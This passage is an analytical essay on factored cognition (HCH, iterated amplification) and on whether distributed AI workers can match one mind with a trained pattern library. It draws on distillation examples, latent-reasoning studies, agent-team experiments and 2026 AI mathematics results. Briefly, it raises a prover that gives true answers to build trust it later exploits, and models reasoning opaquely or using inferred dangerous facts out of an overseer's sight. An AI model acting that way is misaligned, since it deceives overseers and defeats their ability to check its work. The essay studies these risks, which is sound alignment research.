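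A made-up chess example shows how repeated distillation could build depth. Suppose a network can only count pieces. A team of copies looks two plies ahead and counts the pieces in each resulting position, so its judgement has an effective depth of two plies. The network then learns to predict the team's judgement without looking ahead, but loses half a ply of depth. In the next round, the team again looks two plies ahead, but judges the resulting positions with the improved network.

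| Round | Depth of the team's judgement (plies) | Depth of the network's judgement after training (plies) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 15.5 | 15 |

With 30 legal moves per position, looking two plies ahead means judging 900 positions. If each round uses a million training positions, ten rounds require 9 billion judgements. A direct search to 15 plies, without shortcuts, would require about $1.4\times 10^{22}$ judgements for a single position. Each round here adds a fixed amount of depth, whereas each round in the table look-up task doubled the depth because two answers could be joined end to end.

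The loss will probably grow beyond half a ply, because a network of fixed size can store only a limited amount. Progress stops once distillation loses as much depth as the team adds. Search still adds 440 Elo points to Leela's trained network, which suggests that the loss can be large.

AlphaZero learned in roughly this way. Its search usually found better moves than its network would have chosen alone, and the network learned to imitate the search. The finished program seems to have had patterns that even world champions could learn from. At least in chess, a system can create a new library by combining a huge number of short look-aheads. But every game ended in a win, a loss or a draw, which helped to correct the network's mistakes. A tree that answers questions about economic policy has no such result to correct it, so if its workers share a misconception, workers trained on its answers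 will learn it as readily as an insight.

### Whether a tree could know what Ramanujan knew

Even a tree that improves with training has to produce good answers to train on, so it matters how much HCH could know at best. Christiano hopes that HCH is universal, meaning roughly that it knows everything that any computation of limited size knows. *Towards formalizing universality*, his attempt at a definition, compares two sets of beliefs from the point of view of a judge. The first set dominates the second if

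$$\mathbb{E}\big[X\mid\Phi(\mathbb{E}_1,\mathbb{E}_2)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_1[X]\mid\Phi(\mathbb{E}_1,\mathbb{E}_2)\big].$$

Here X is any quantity with a limited range, $\mathbb{E}$ is the judge's expectation, $\mathbb{E}_1$ and $\mathbb{E}_2$ are the expectations implied by the two sets of beliefs, and Φ is any simple fact about those two sets. This means a judge who learns both sets of beliefs will always agree with the first. HCH "epistemically dominates" a computation if HCH's answers dominate every set of beliefs that one could reasonably attribute to the computation.

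Suppose an AI theorem prover that reasons as Ramanujan did gives a conjecture a 95% chance of being true, and HCH gives it 70%. If HCH dominates the prover, a judge who sees both estimates will still say 70%, perhaps because HCH has already taken the prover's reasons into account. If seeing the 95% would move the judge above 70%, the prover's estimate reflects information that HCH's lacks.

Alex Zhu, who asked whether HCH could dominate such a prover, accepted that explicit reasoning could verify Ramanujan's results but doubted that it could generate them. A tree that can check formulas could in principle find them by trying every possibility. But an alphabet of 20 symbols gives about $10^{39}$ strings of 30 symbols, so the tree needs some way to choose which ones to check.

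The commenter who thought that HCH would first have to reverse-engineer the prover noted that Christiano had assumed this would take little extra computation. On that assumption, HCH should be able to dominate any computation that fits within a budget of N by using a budget of kN, where k is a fixed number. If k is 10 and the prover has a budget of a million steps, HCH would need 10 million. If the budget HCH needed grew with the square of the prover's, it would need a trillion. The commenter thought it might grow even faster, because understanding the prover could require new theory, such as how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted.

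Someone replied in a later discussion that HCH may rely on an intuition "because it works". Suppose the prover has correctly predicted whether each of 20 conjectures is true, and a coin flip would have had an even chance of getting each one right. Luck would produce that record only about once in a million times, so HCH has good reason to trust the next prediction without knowing where it came from. That trust is harder to justify if the intuition also implies things nobody can check. The argument fails completely if the prover gives true answers only to gain trust that it later exploits.

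This reply makes HCH's task much easier, but only by giving it access to a prover that already has the library. Similarly, in Christiano's practical proposals, the model answering the tree's questions trains jointly with the opaque system or shares its weights. He doubts any of these proposals would be universal without additional mechanisms.

### Workers who may see only a few words

Sharing the weights doesn't help if a worker's context is too short to evoke the relevant patterns. William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes two versions of Christiano's proposal. In the high-bandwidth version, a worker has between 15 minutes and a day and can read as much as that time allows. In the low-bandwidth version, a worker may read only inputs from a limited set, although it can pass longer messages to other workers without opening them.

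The restriction is for security. An input such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat might corrupt a worker, which might then pass it on to others. If there are few enough possible inputs, the designers can try to verify that none of them would corrupt a worker. Christiano guessed that a set of $10^{8}$ inputs would probably be safe and a set of $10^{30}$ probably unsafe. According to Saunders, this range corresponds to arbitrary phrases of two to seven words from a vocabulary of 10,000, or to between six and 24 pixels of a greyscale image.

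In chess, there are about 75 million ways to choose three pieces and their squares, so a worker at the lower limit could see three pieces at a time. At the upper limit it could see about 14, only slightly more than the dozen or so in the core of a typical template. The worker might know thousands of templates and still never see enough of the board to recognise one.

Saunders also points out that the designers could record a worker's response to every possible input and replace the worker with the resulting table. At ten seconds per input, 140 people working full time could fill in a table of $10^{8}$ entries in about a year. That is 2,000 times the usual estimate of the number of chunks a chess master knows, so the table could hold enough patterns. The difficulty is that each entry can depend on only a tiny piece of the problem. Anyone who doubts that a team of such tables could do a task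 should also doubt that low-bandwidth workers could.

In a forum discussion of translation, one participant asked how a fluent human translator could contribute under these conditions. The participant could think of only one method, which was to have the translator carry out a neural network's calculations as a "human neuron", ignoring everything they knew about what the words meant.

Christiano suggested that workers could instead analyse meaning. Given a 20-word sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still, they would consider every way of splitting it in two, list the plausible meanings of each half, and ask how well each pair of meanings fitted together. They would then do the same with each half. This would take about 1.2 billion questions about phrases if the workers never reused an answer. But the sentence contains only 210 different phrases of consecutive words, so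 reusing answers would eliminate nearly all of those questions.

The workers would still miss some of what a fluent speaker notices. For example, a reader may need to have seen a complaint two pages earlier to know how bitter "great, another meeting" is. Christiano acknowledges that workers who see only small pieces of a text would translate less well than a person normally does. He thinks the system could make up for this by learning to safely use outside help, such as human translators.

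The other participant also objected that Christiano's method required a skill that might be harder to learn. Machines had learned to translate from examples, but his method required them to understand linguistics well enough to explain the meaning of phrases. Christiano agreed that this is a general limitation of iterated amplification. Some recent evidence suggests that a model can translate a language well without explaining it well. *Oversight of automated research via summarisation* found that a model could translate a made-up language with 93% accuracy but wrote much less useful summaries of its grammar for a weaker model.

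The participants also discussed how the system would learn from a customer who sent back badly translated sentences. Ordinary training works out how much each of a network's weights contributed to an error and adjusts them all. In a tree, it may be unclear which of a billion answers caused the error. Saunders suggested starting from the corrected translation and asking at each step which smaller answers would have to change. This could work if a worker had misunderstood one word, but it would be harder if the translation depended on weighing many small pieces of evidence about the context.

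Christiano also tried a game with images. Two players argue about what a picture shows, supporting claims such as "it's a cat" with simpler ones about the shape of its ears. If their disagreement comes down to a single pixel, the judge may look at it. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest player could win quite easily and that amplification could therefore classify images. But both players had seen the whole picture. Like the later proofs of Ramanujan's results, the game is better evidence that workers can check recognition in small pieces than that they can recognize something that way.

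### Combining facts within one set of weights

A high-bandwidth worker with a trained library avoids most of these problems if it can combine what it knows. Models can sometimes do this even when the relevant information was scattered across their training data. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to predict the distances and directions between known cities and five unknown places with names like "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the unknown place, and no training example gave its real name. Without writing out any reasoning, the trained models could often say that City 50337 was Paris, which country it was in and what people ate there.

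The same method taught models a coin's bias from individual flips and a function's definition from examples of its inputs and outputs. The results were unreliable, especially for complicated functions, but GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks where the researchers compared them.

GPT-3.5 did worse when it had to read the examples in its context instead of training on them, and going from 10 to 200 examples barely helped. But the models could not reason in writing about the examples in their context, and they saw thousands more in training, so this result doesn't show that information has to be in the weights before a model can combine it. Workers who could write to one another would find the city easily, because three accurate distances are normally enough to fix a point on the globe. The advantage of training is that nobody has to realise in advance that the scattered examples belong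 together, whereas a coordinator who assigns work to separate specialists does.

Combining two facts can be difficult for a network. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. The model has to recall that she was born in 1989, and then that Camilo José Cela won that year. If it must answer immediately, it has to do both steps internally.

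Balesni and colleagues taught several models invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned the individual facts almost perfectly. They could usually say where Russ's spouse was born if they wrote out their steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Making a model store the first fact in earlier layers than the second didn't help.

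The models did better than chance when the two facts had appeared in the same training document. When one fact was invented and the other was real, a model answered about 20% of the questions correctly. Balesni and colleagues suspect that a network which learns whom Russ married represents Hay as an answer, but needs a different representation to look up where Hay was born. They say they can't explain why combining an invented fact with a real one works better.

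Larger and newer models perform much better. At the start of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* how often models could chain real facts without written reasoning.

| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance with four facts. Greenblatt designed the questions so that guessing the most common answer would rarely work. There is a small chance that Gemini was reasoning out of sight, because users can't turn its reasoning off and Greenblatt had to use a workaround. Even so, Opus 4 did clearly better than GPT-4.

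Smaller models still struggle to combine facts, even when the facts are in the context and don't have to be recalled. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which the text gave three people's birth years and stated which other people had been born in the same year as each of them. The models then had to give the birth year of one of these others. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Transformers, the standard type of language model, reached only about 50% with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

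Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a likely reason by training small networks from scratch. The networks could answer a new two-step question only if its second fact had already served as a second step in training. The lower layers correctly worked out the intermediate answer. But if that second fact had appeared only on its own in training, the upper layers had mostly learned to output the lower layers' result rather than use it for another look-up. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same layers twice, the second pass could look up facts as the first did, and the problem largely disappeared.

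Reusing layers is not always enough. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested three networks: an ordinary one, one that reused its layers, and an earlier improved design. None correctly answered more than 1.2% of questions in which the intermediate item had never played that role in training. Zhang and Chen note that reusing layers can work with many more two-step examples per fact, which may explain why their result differs from Zhang and colleagues'.

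Their own design converts the intermediate answer into the form in which the network normally receives a word, as if the network had output the word and then read it back in. Two of the three versions learned to answer nearly all the questions when training rewarded only the final answer. When trained to predict every word, as language models normally are, the best version reached 78% on average before getting worse. It could still recall both facts but had become worse at using the intermediate answer in the second step.

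These experiments weaken the case for keeping everything in one mind. A model that knows both facts can still fail to combine them, whereas two workers who each knew one fact could answer the question about Russ by passing on a single name. Short contexts can also help a model learn the right method. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) compared models that read all their earlier reasoning with models that solved each subtask in a separate context. Separate contexts offered little advantage on problems like those in training, but they did better on unfamiliar ones. This is because a model that sees all its earlier reasoning may learn to rely on clues outside the current subtask, and those clues may be missing from new problems.

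The experiments on chained facts don't test the kind of recognition the second premise is about, though. When a question asks about Russ's spouse, the first fact to look up is obvious, but a chess master may have to notice a relation between two pieces before there is anything to look up.

### Harder to inspect

Putting the library into the weights makes the work harder to check, which loses part of factored cognition's appeal. When HCH follows a table for 64 steps, 127 workers each leave a question and an answer that someone can check. After six rounds of distillation, the model gives only the final number. An overseer can ask the model for the first 32 steps and then for the next 32, and see whether the result matches its 64-step answer. This can reveal an error, but it doesn't show how the model found either answer.

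The model may also know things that nobody deliberately taught it. Treutlein and colleagues warn that even if every statement of a dangerous fact is removed from the training data, a model could infer the fact from indirect evidence, just as their model inferred that City 50337 was Paris. It could then use this knowledge without writing it down.

Redwood Research attributes most of models' gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning, which people can read. Its paper *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. The length of task that models can complete without written reasoning has grown about half as fast as the length of software task they can complete with it. In an earlier study, the length of software task they could complete with written reasoning doubled every 182 days.

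But visible text doesn't always reveal the reasoning. When Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, Gemini 3 Pro's success rate rose from 46% to 60% on two-fact questions and from 18% to 34% on three-fact questions. The numbers contained no information about the answer, but they gave the model more room for internal computation.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without showing it. The measure, based on work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something a person can interpret, such as written reasoning. Extra passes through the same layers, which helped Zhang and colleagues' networks combine facts, make this chain longer. They would therefore make a large model's reasoning harder to follow, unless the model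 wrote down its intermediate answers between passes.

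## Experiments on divided work, with people and with AI agents

Copies of a trained model all have the same pattern library. If a team of them solves a problem, that shows they can divide the work, but not that the library could be divided among them. Testing that would take workers who each know only part of what the problem requires. Few experiments meet this condition, and most let the workers read far more than a worker in HCH could.

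### Programming in ten-minute turns

Between September and November 2018, Ought tried dividing work among people in a relay game. Players worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. The first player read the problem and had ten minutes to make notes in a shared document and write code in a shared editor. Another player, who had seen none of this work, then took over for ten minutes, and the relay continued until someone found an answer the website accepted. One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

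A simple example asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. For 5 there are six ways, from 4 + 1 down to five ones. Let w(n, m) be the number of ways to write n using no number larger than m. Every such sum either contains m or doesn't, so

$$w(n,m)=w(n,m-1)+w(n-m,m).$$

A program based on this rule finds w(100, 99) almost instantly. A programmer who recognises the type of problem can write the program in a few minutes, but someone who starts by listing sums may leave the next player with nothing useful.

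Ought's 103 volunteers worked for a total of 48 hours, in 288 turns. They started 40 problems, spending an average of about 72 minutes on each, and solved four. If the estimate for solo work is right, the same programmers working alone could have finished between 32 and 144 such problems in the same time.

The experimenters concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient, because they had not made a rigorous comparison and the players might have improved with practice. Only 25 of the 40 chains had more than five players, and a small group did much of the work. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, later said it had revealed little about factored cognition in general. He could not tell whether the groups struggled because of the problems, the teams or the software.

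The individual chains are more informative than the total. On one problem, three players built on each other's code and got the right answer. On another, 13 attempts produced an answer off by only 0.00000001, which counted as wrong.

The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on a problem about pandigital step numbers. These contain all ten digits, and each digit differs from the next by one. The players' program recorded which digits a number had used, but when the last player stopped, one line still wrongly marked the first digit as unused. The program would therefore have rejected 9876543210, where the 9 appears only at the start.

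Ten minutes is too little time to read a program of that size and find one wrong line. But a player could have tested it by asking how many of these numbers have exactly ten digits. The correct answer is one, since a number can't start with 0, and the faulty program would probably have given zero. A player who knew nothing about the rest of the problem could have run this test if an earlier player had suggested it.

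One participant described the same difficulty. Some turns began with a ten-page document and no clear next step, and reading the document took the full ten minutes. The participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

All the players could program, and each could read everything earlier players had written. The relay therefore tested whether people with broadly similar libraries can work in short turns, not whether people who can't program could have replaced them.

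### Wentworth and Shah on the relay

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, considers the result a predictable failure. He heard from a participant that the notes were mostly useless and that players kept repeating each other's work. Eventually someone, usually the same person, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in one turn. Wentworth argues that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people would have expected this. He presents his post as a deliberately one-sided "rant" but stands by the prediction.

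If the story is accurate, it supports the recognition argument's first premise, because one person drawing on their own library did what a chain of people passing explicit notes could not. But the relay players solved only four problems, and in at least one they did build on each other's work.

Rohin Shah replied that he had predicted much the same thing before anyone played. For one hard problem, he had expected the relay to take more than 50 times as long as he would need alone, or over 250 hours (1,500 turns). He thought it might never succeed unless one of the players was an expert who could solve the problem in ten minutes. For a 45-minute problem, he thought it plausible that the fifth player would read the question, ignore the first four players and work out the answer.

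The two agree about what happened but disagree about whether it applies to AI. Shah thinks it doesn't, mainly because every position in an AI team can use the same model. Developers can work out an elaborate way of coordinating once and then use it everywhere, whereas each person in a large organisation has to learn it separately. He also thinks AI workers could lack the private aims that cause office politics, and that their number could grow exponentially, far beyond the size of any human organisation. He would have been significantly more optimistic about the relay if each player had had 30 minutes.

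Wentworth accepts the point about coordination, but says that if coordination is what would make HCH work better than a company, researchers should treat it as central and test it on people first. He is less convinced that having many workers would help, since organisations seem to get worse as they grow. He also worries that if workers pass on whatever persuades them, a convincing error can reach the top of a large tree even though everyone is honest.

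One of Wentworth's other examples is closer to a division of the library. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows contract law. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in law would usually write a better contract than the owner and lawyer together. He has seen similar problems between product designers and engineers. Byrnes met the same difficulty with lasers and algorithms. Wentworth's account, like Byrnes's, rests on one person's experience at work.

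### Crowds against world champions

Two chess matches come closer to testing whether people can combine different libraries. In 1999, Garry Kasparov played a single game against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet. The game lasted four months, with about a day for each move. Kasparov won after 62 moves, but said that he had put more effort into it than into any other game.

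The voters had a lot of help. Four strong teenage players published recommendations, and one of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, became the team's unofficial leader. She and her helpers collected analysis from the match's discussion forum and from grandmasters. The World played every move she recommended from move 10 to move 50. Voters could also use chess programs to check for tactical mistakes.

A vote by itself is a poor way to combine libraries. If 1% of voters notice the best move and 60% prefer a natural but weaker one, the weaker move wins, however many people vote. The 1% can help only if they explain their idea and others can check it. A voter who would never have found a sacrifice may still follow the analysis of why it works. The forum and Krush's recommendations did more to combine what people knew than the vote.

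Magnus Carlsen played a similar match in 2025 against more than 143,000 people. The match used freestyle chess, where the back-row pieces start in a random order, so memorised openings are less useful. Carlsen had White, and the World held him to a draw after 32 moves by checking his king until the same position had occurred three times.

Almost none of these voters could have come close to drawing with Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, on their own. But by 2025 a free chess program on a phone could beat him, and voters had a day for each move. Even a small share of voters using such programs could have influenced the result, and nobody can tell how many did.

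Both matches are better tests of combining knowledge than the relay, because people with different libraries worked together. But they are poor tests of HCH, because every voter saw the whole board and had hours to study it. The 1999 team also depended heavily on a few people who could have played well alone.

### One agent or several at the same cost

Developers of AI agents often report that a team does better than a single agent, but the team has usually done more computation. In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a research system in which a lead agent sends out subagents to search the web in parallel. The system beat a single agent by 90% on the company's own test. It did especially well on questions such as who sits on the boards of all the information technology companies in a stock index, where each subagent can look up a few companies. But Anthropic reported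 that agents typically use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and teams of agents about 15 times as many. In its analysis of another test of web searching, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with teams across 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising a team, giving both the same tools and token budgets. On financial analysis, which splits easily into separate investigations, a team with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. On web browsing, a team with a coordinator did barely better than a single agent, while a team whose agents talked directly to one another did 9% better. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

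A fixed budget explains much of this pattern. Suppose an agent has 100,000 tokens and a plan takes 60,000 tokens of connected reasoning. One agent can finish it, but four agents with 25,000 tokens each must hand the work over at least twice, and every handover uses tokens to explain what has happened so far. Separate investigations avoid this overhead because no agent needs to know how the others reached their results.

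Kim and colleagues also found that errors multiplied about 17-fold when agents worked independently but only about fourfold when a coordinator checked their work. However, once a single agent could solve around 45% of a set of tasks, adding more agents tended to help little or make results worse. As models improve, more tasks will pass that point.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking Token Budgets* (2026), Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well. Let C be everything that one agent could read, M a message that another agent writes after reading C, and Y the correct answer. A result called the data processing inequality then says that

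$$I(Y;M)\le I(Y;C),$$

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. This is why the half-board summary in the earlier chess example could lose the undefended rook.

The inequality assumes that the agent perfectly uses what it reads. A real model may overlook a sentence in the middle of a long text, and a good summary can then help. Tran and Kiela therefore expected teams to become competitive when a single agent uses its context badly. In their tests on questions that require several connected facts, single agents matched or beat teams with the same number of reasoning tokens.

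These comparisons are mostly about dividing labour. The agents in a team usually run on the same or similar models, so each already has a broad library of patterns. The results suggest that a problem with separate parts can be worth dividing, but a long chain of dependent steps often isn't.

### A million steps with almost no context

One long chain of dependent steps did divide extremely well. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes

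$$2^{20}-1=1{,}048{,}575$$

moves. Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of a small language model. The worker received the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. It did not need to know how the puzzle had reached that point.

Even a very reliable worker would fail over so many steps, so the researchers asked for several answers to each one. They discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and accepted an answer once it had k more votes than any other. If each vote is independently correct with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the probability of accepting the correct move is

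$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

For a worker who is right 99.8% of the time, small changes in k make an enormous difference.

| Required lead in votes, k | Chance of a wrong move at one step | Chance of finishing without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 500 | About $10^{-912}$ |
| 2 | 1 in 249,000 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1 in 124 million | 99.2% |
| 4 | 1 in 62 billion | 99.998% |

The table is an illustration. The real system used a lead of three votes and completed the puzzle without an error. Voting would not have helped if the workers had all tended to make the same mistake.

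The researchers gave every worker a known rule for solving the puzzle, which is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn and make the only legal move with another disk on the turns in between. A person could learn this rule in a minute. The experiment shows that workers doing tiny tasks can carry out a very long plan, but not that they could have discovered it. The workers also needed almost no library, since this one rule covers every position.

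### Open problems solved by one agent

Testing the recognition argument against discovery requires problems that nobody had solved, and AI systems solved many of these in 2026. That October, OpenAI announced hundreds of results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chat service. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

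*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems and that the release contained 722 papers on 372 of them. The release included complete solutions to about 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Only 21% were counterexamples, which a system might find by trying many possibilities, and the rest were general proofs.

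Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took between 1 million and 20 million tokens, which they take to rule out a team of thousands. A person who reads 2,500 words in ten minutes would need at least two days to read a million tokens. Each result therefore came from a single worker with a trained library and a lot of time, almost the opposite of a worker in HCH. The release is strong evidence that a model can use a library from training to make discoveries, but it doesn't test whether short-lived workers could have made them.

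The results themselves were easier to divide. One of the papers proves that no algorithm can decide, for every equation, whether it has a solution in fractions (Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions). Leech and colleagues note that the 62-page proof depends on two other papers in the same release. A theorem is ideal for passing between workers because it may take a hundred pages to prove but only a few lines to state, and whoever uses it can ignore the proof. The search for a proof consists largely of half-formed ideas, which don't have this advantage.

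### Teams that shared messages and memory

OpenAI had used a very different approach a month earlier. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 agents worked under the direction of the company's mathematicians on a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can.

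According to OpenAI figures quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, the agents took about 88 hours to resolve the problem, sent 2.7 million messages and produced roughly 130 billion tokens. That is 270 messages per agent, or one about every 20 minutes, with 48,000 tokens of output for each message sent. MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI Says AI System Solved Navier-Stokes Problem After 88 Hours* adds that the agents explored different approaches, exchanged intermediate findings and used a coding agent to combine promising ideas.

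If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, compared with about 250,000 in Ought's hypothetical tree of workers. But each of Ought's workers stops after 15 minutes, whereas these agents could work for more than three days and respond to what others had found. That makes them closer to Byrnes's meeting of specialists than to HCH. They also all ran on one model, so they divided the work but each had the same library of learned patterns.

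Anthropic's Claude reached an earlier result with a smaller team. In August 2026, Anthropic announced progress on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function. The places where this function equals zero determine how the prime numbers are distributed, and the hypothesis says all the relevant zeros lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%.

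Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again and then sent little except encouragement. Over the next day and a half, Claude coordinated about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's work. When they had a result, other subagents looked for counterexamples and proved it again from scratch.

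Two recent lines of work had made it possible to use certain techniques from 1973 without assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Claude's key step was to combine this work with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. Anthropic describes the decisive move as treating an entire space of functions at once, including the parts that come from zeros on the critical line and from zeros off it.

This seems to support the second premise, since a worker who examined either part alone would have missed the connection. But the parts were all in published papers, and every agent had the same trained knowledge to understand them with. The effort used 31 million output tokens, or about half a million per subagent if the subagents produced all of them. Anthropic's announcement doesn't identify which agent first saw the connection, so we can't tell whether the idea came from a narrow subtask or from the coordinator's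 view of the whole.

### How the Cohen–Lenstra team found its idea

Google DeepMind's proof of a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture gives a clearer picture of how a team of agents can share its work. The conjecture is about number systems in which factorisation goes wrong. Among ordinary whole numbers, 6 can be split into primes only as 2 × 3. If we also allow numbers that involve √−5, there is a second way:

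$$6=2\times 3=(1+\sqrt{-5})(1-\sqrt{-5}).$$

The class group of a number system is a finite collection that measures how badly unique factorisation fails there. Its elements can be added together, and some give zero when five copies of the same element are added. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that the number of these elements, counting zero, averages exactly 2 across the imaginary quadratic fields, a large family of number systems. Mathematicians had proved the corresponding statement for three in 1971 but could not even show that the average for five was finite.

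According to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, DeepMind's Cogentic system made the breakthrough by replacing the five-part condition with two simpler ones. For an element x, it introduced a second element y and required

$$2x=y\quad\text{and}\quad 2y=-x.$$

The new equations, 2x = y and 2y = −x, together give 4x = 2y = −x, so 5x = 0. Each can be written as a sum of three terms that equals zero, such as x + x − y = 0. Manjul Bhargava had already found a way to represent three elements that add up to zero by a cube with a whole number at each of its eight corners. The system could therefore describe the problem with two joined cubes, which brought the problem close to the case that mathematicians understood.

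Anyone can check this algebra in a minute, but no one had made it work in over 40 years. It was only the beginning of a 191-page paper. Counting the pairs of cubes produced large errors that no longer cancelled in an obvious way. Cogentic used ergodic theory, a branch of mathematics about the long-run behaviour of moving systems, to show that these errors average out to zero.

According to 新智元, Cogentic works in rounds. In each round, a coordinator divides the problem into several directions, and independent provers explore them in parallel. One group of reviewers criticises each draft, while another compares all the drafts from the round to find shared mistakes. Both groups assume every step is wrong until proved. If a rejected draft contains a sound intermediate result, the system rechecks it and saves it in a permanent record. It also records dead ends so later agents can avoid them.

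This record contains reliable results and a list of approaches not worth repeating, which many of the relay players lacked. Agentic proof systems often keep a similar record. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI for formal mathematics, describes workflows that keep accepted fragments and failed branches from one model call to the next. In *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a coordinator tracks the state of the whole project and can abandon the original plan, while other agents work on subproblems.

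A shared record can also spread mistakes. Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *Viva La Vida*, followed another system through 186 hours of work on an open problem. The system stored intermediate results, or lemmas, some of which it extracted from reviews of failed proofs. Of its 93 lemmas, 24 came from arguments that the reviewers had rejected, and the system had removed the reasons for the rejection. A later agent would have seen what looked like a usable statement, with no sign that reviewers had rejected the argument behind it.

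This is close to what Wentworth feared, although the cause was a badly designed record rather than a persuasive message. The reviewing process also failed. Three models had to agree before the system accepted a proof, but in 10 of 12 reviews at least one of them returned an error or an unreadable answer, which the system counted as a refusal. However, one reviewer approved three false solutions that another rejected, so relying on the first reviewer alone would have been worse. Even if designers need to work out coordination only once, as Shah hopes, an error in their design can affect every worker.

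The Cohen–Lenstra project had one human collaborator, the mathematician Carlo Pagano. According to 新智元, Pagano said he grasped the central idea only after the agents had completed their proof. He then turned it into a method that works for any odd prime, not just five, and gave it back to the agents. Using this method, Cogentic found a new proof of the 1971 theorem and the main result of a second paper, while another DeepMind system improved the known bound for seven.

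The key idea for five therefore came from the agents, though the research team had urged them to go beyond a partial result and find the exact value. Dividing the problem may still have taken expertise. Cogentic's coordinator is not allowed to express mathematical opinions or favour any approach, but it has to choose the directions. It runs on the same internal version of Gemini 4 as the provers, so it has the same library of patterns, even though it is not supposed to use that library to guess the answer.

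### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the community behind Lean, a programming language for checking proofs by computer, has verified it. The proof is unusual because a mathematician who worked on it has described how human and machine knowledge came together.

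Alpöge had hoped since his student days to work on the problem. He prepared by trying to learn every tool he might eventually "recognize in the problem". This is close to building a pattern library for a single problem over many years.

One of those patterns was an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov. It proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields, number systems in which polynomials play the part of whole numbers. The argument involves counting the solutions of an equation. One constructs a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, and does so with high multiplicity, which means that each solution counts as a root many times over. A polynomial of degree D has at most D roots when each counts as often as its multiplicity. If every solution has multiplicity m, there can be at most

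$$\frac{D}{m}$$

solutions. With degree 1,000 and multiplicity 10, for example, there are no more than 100.

Alpöge says he immediately recognised that one of the arguments OpenAI had released was Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. Others could read the same text, but he knew the pattern and could see what was missing. A published proof is a very narrow channel, but it was enough to pass the idea from one company's model to another company's mathematician because he already knew so much.

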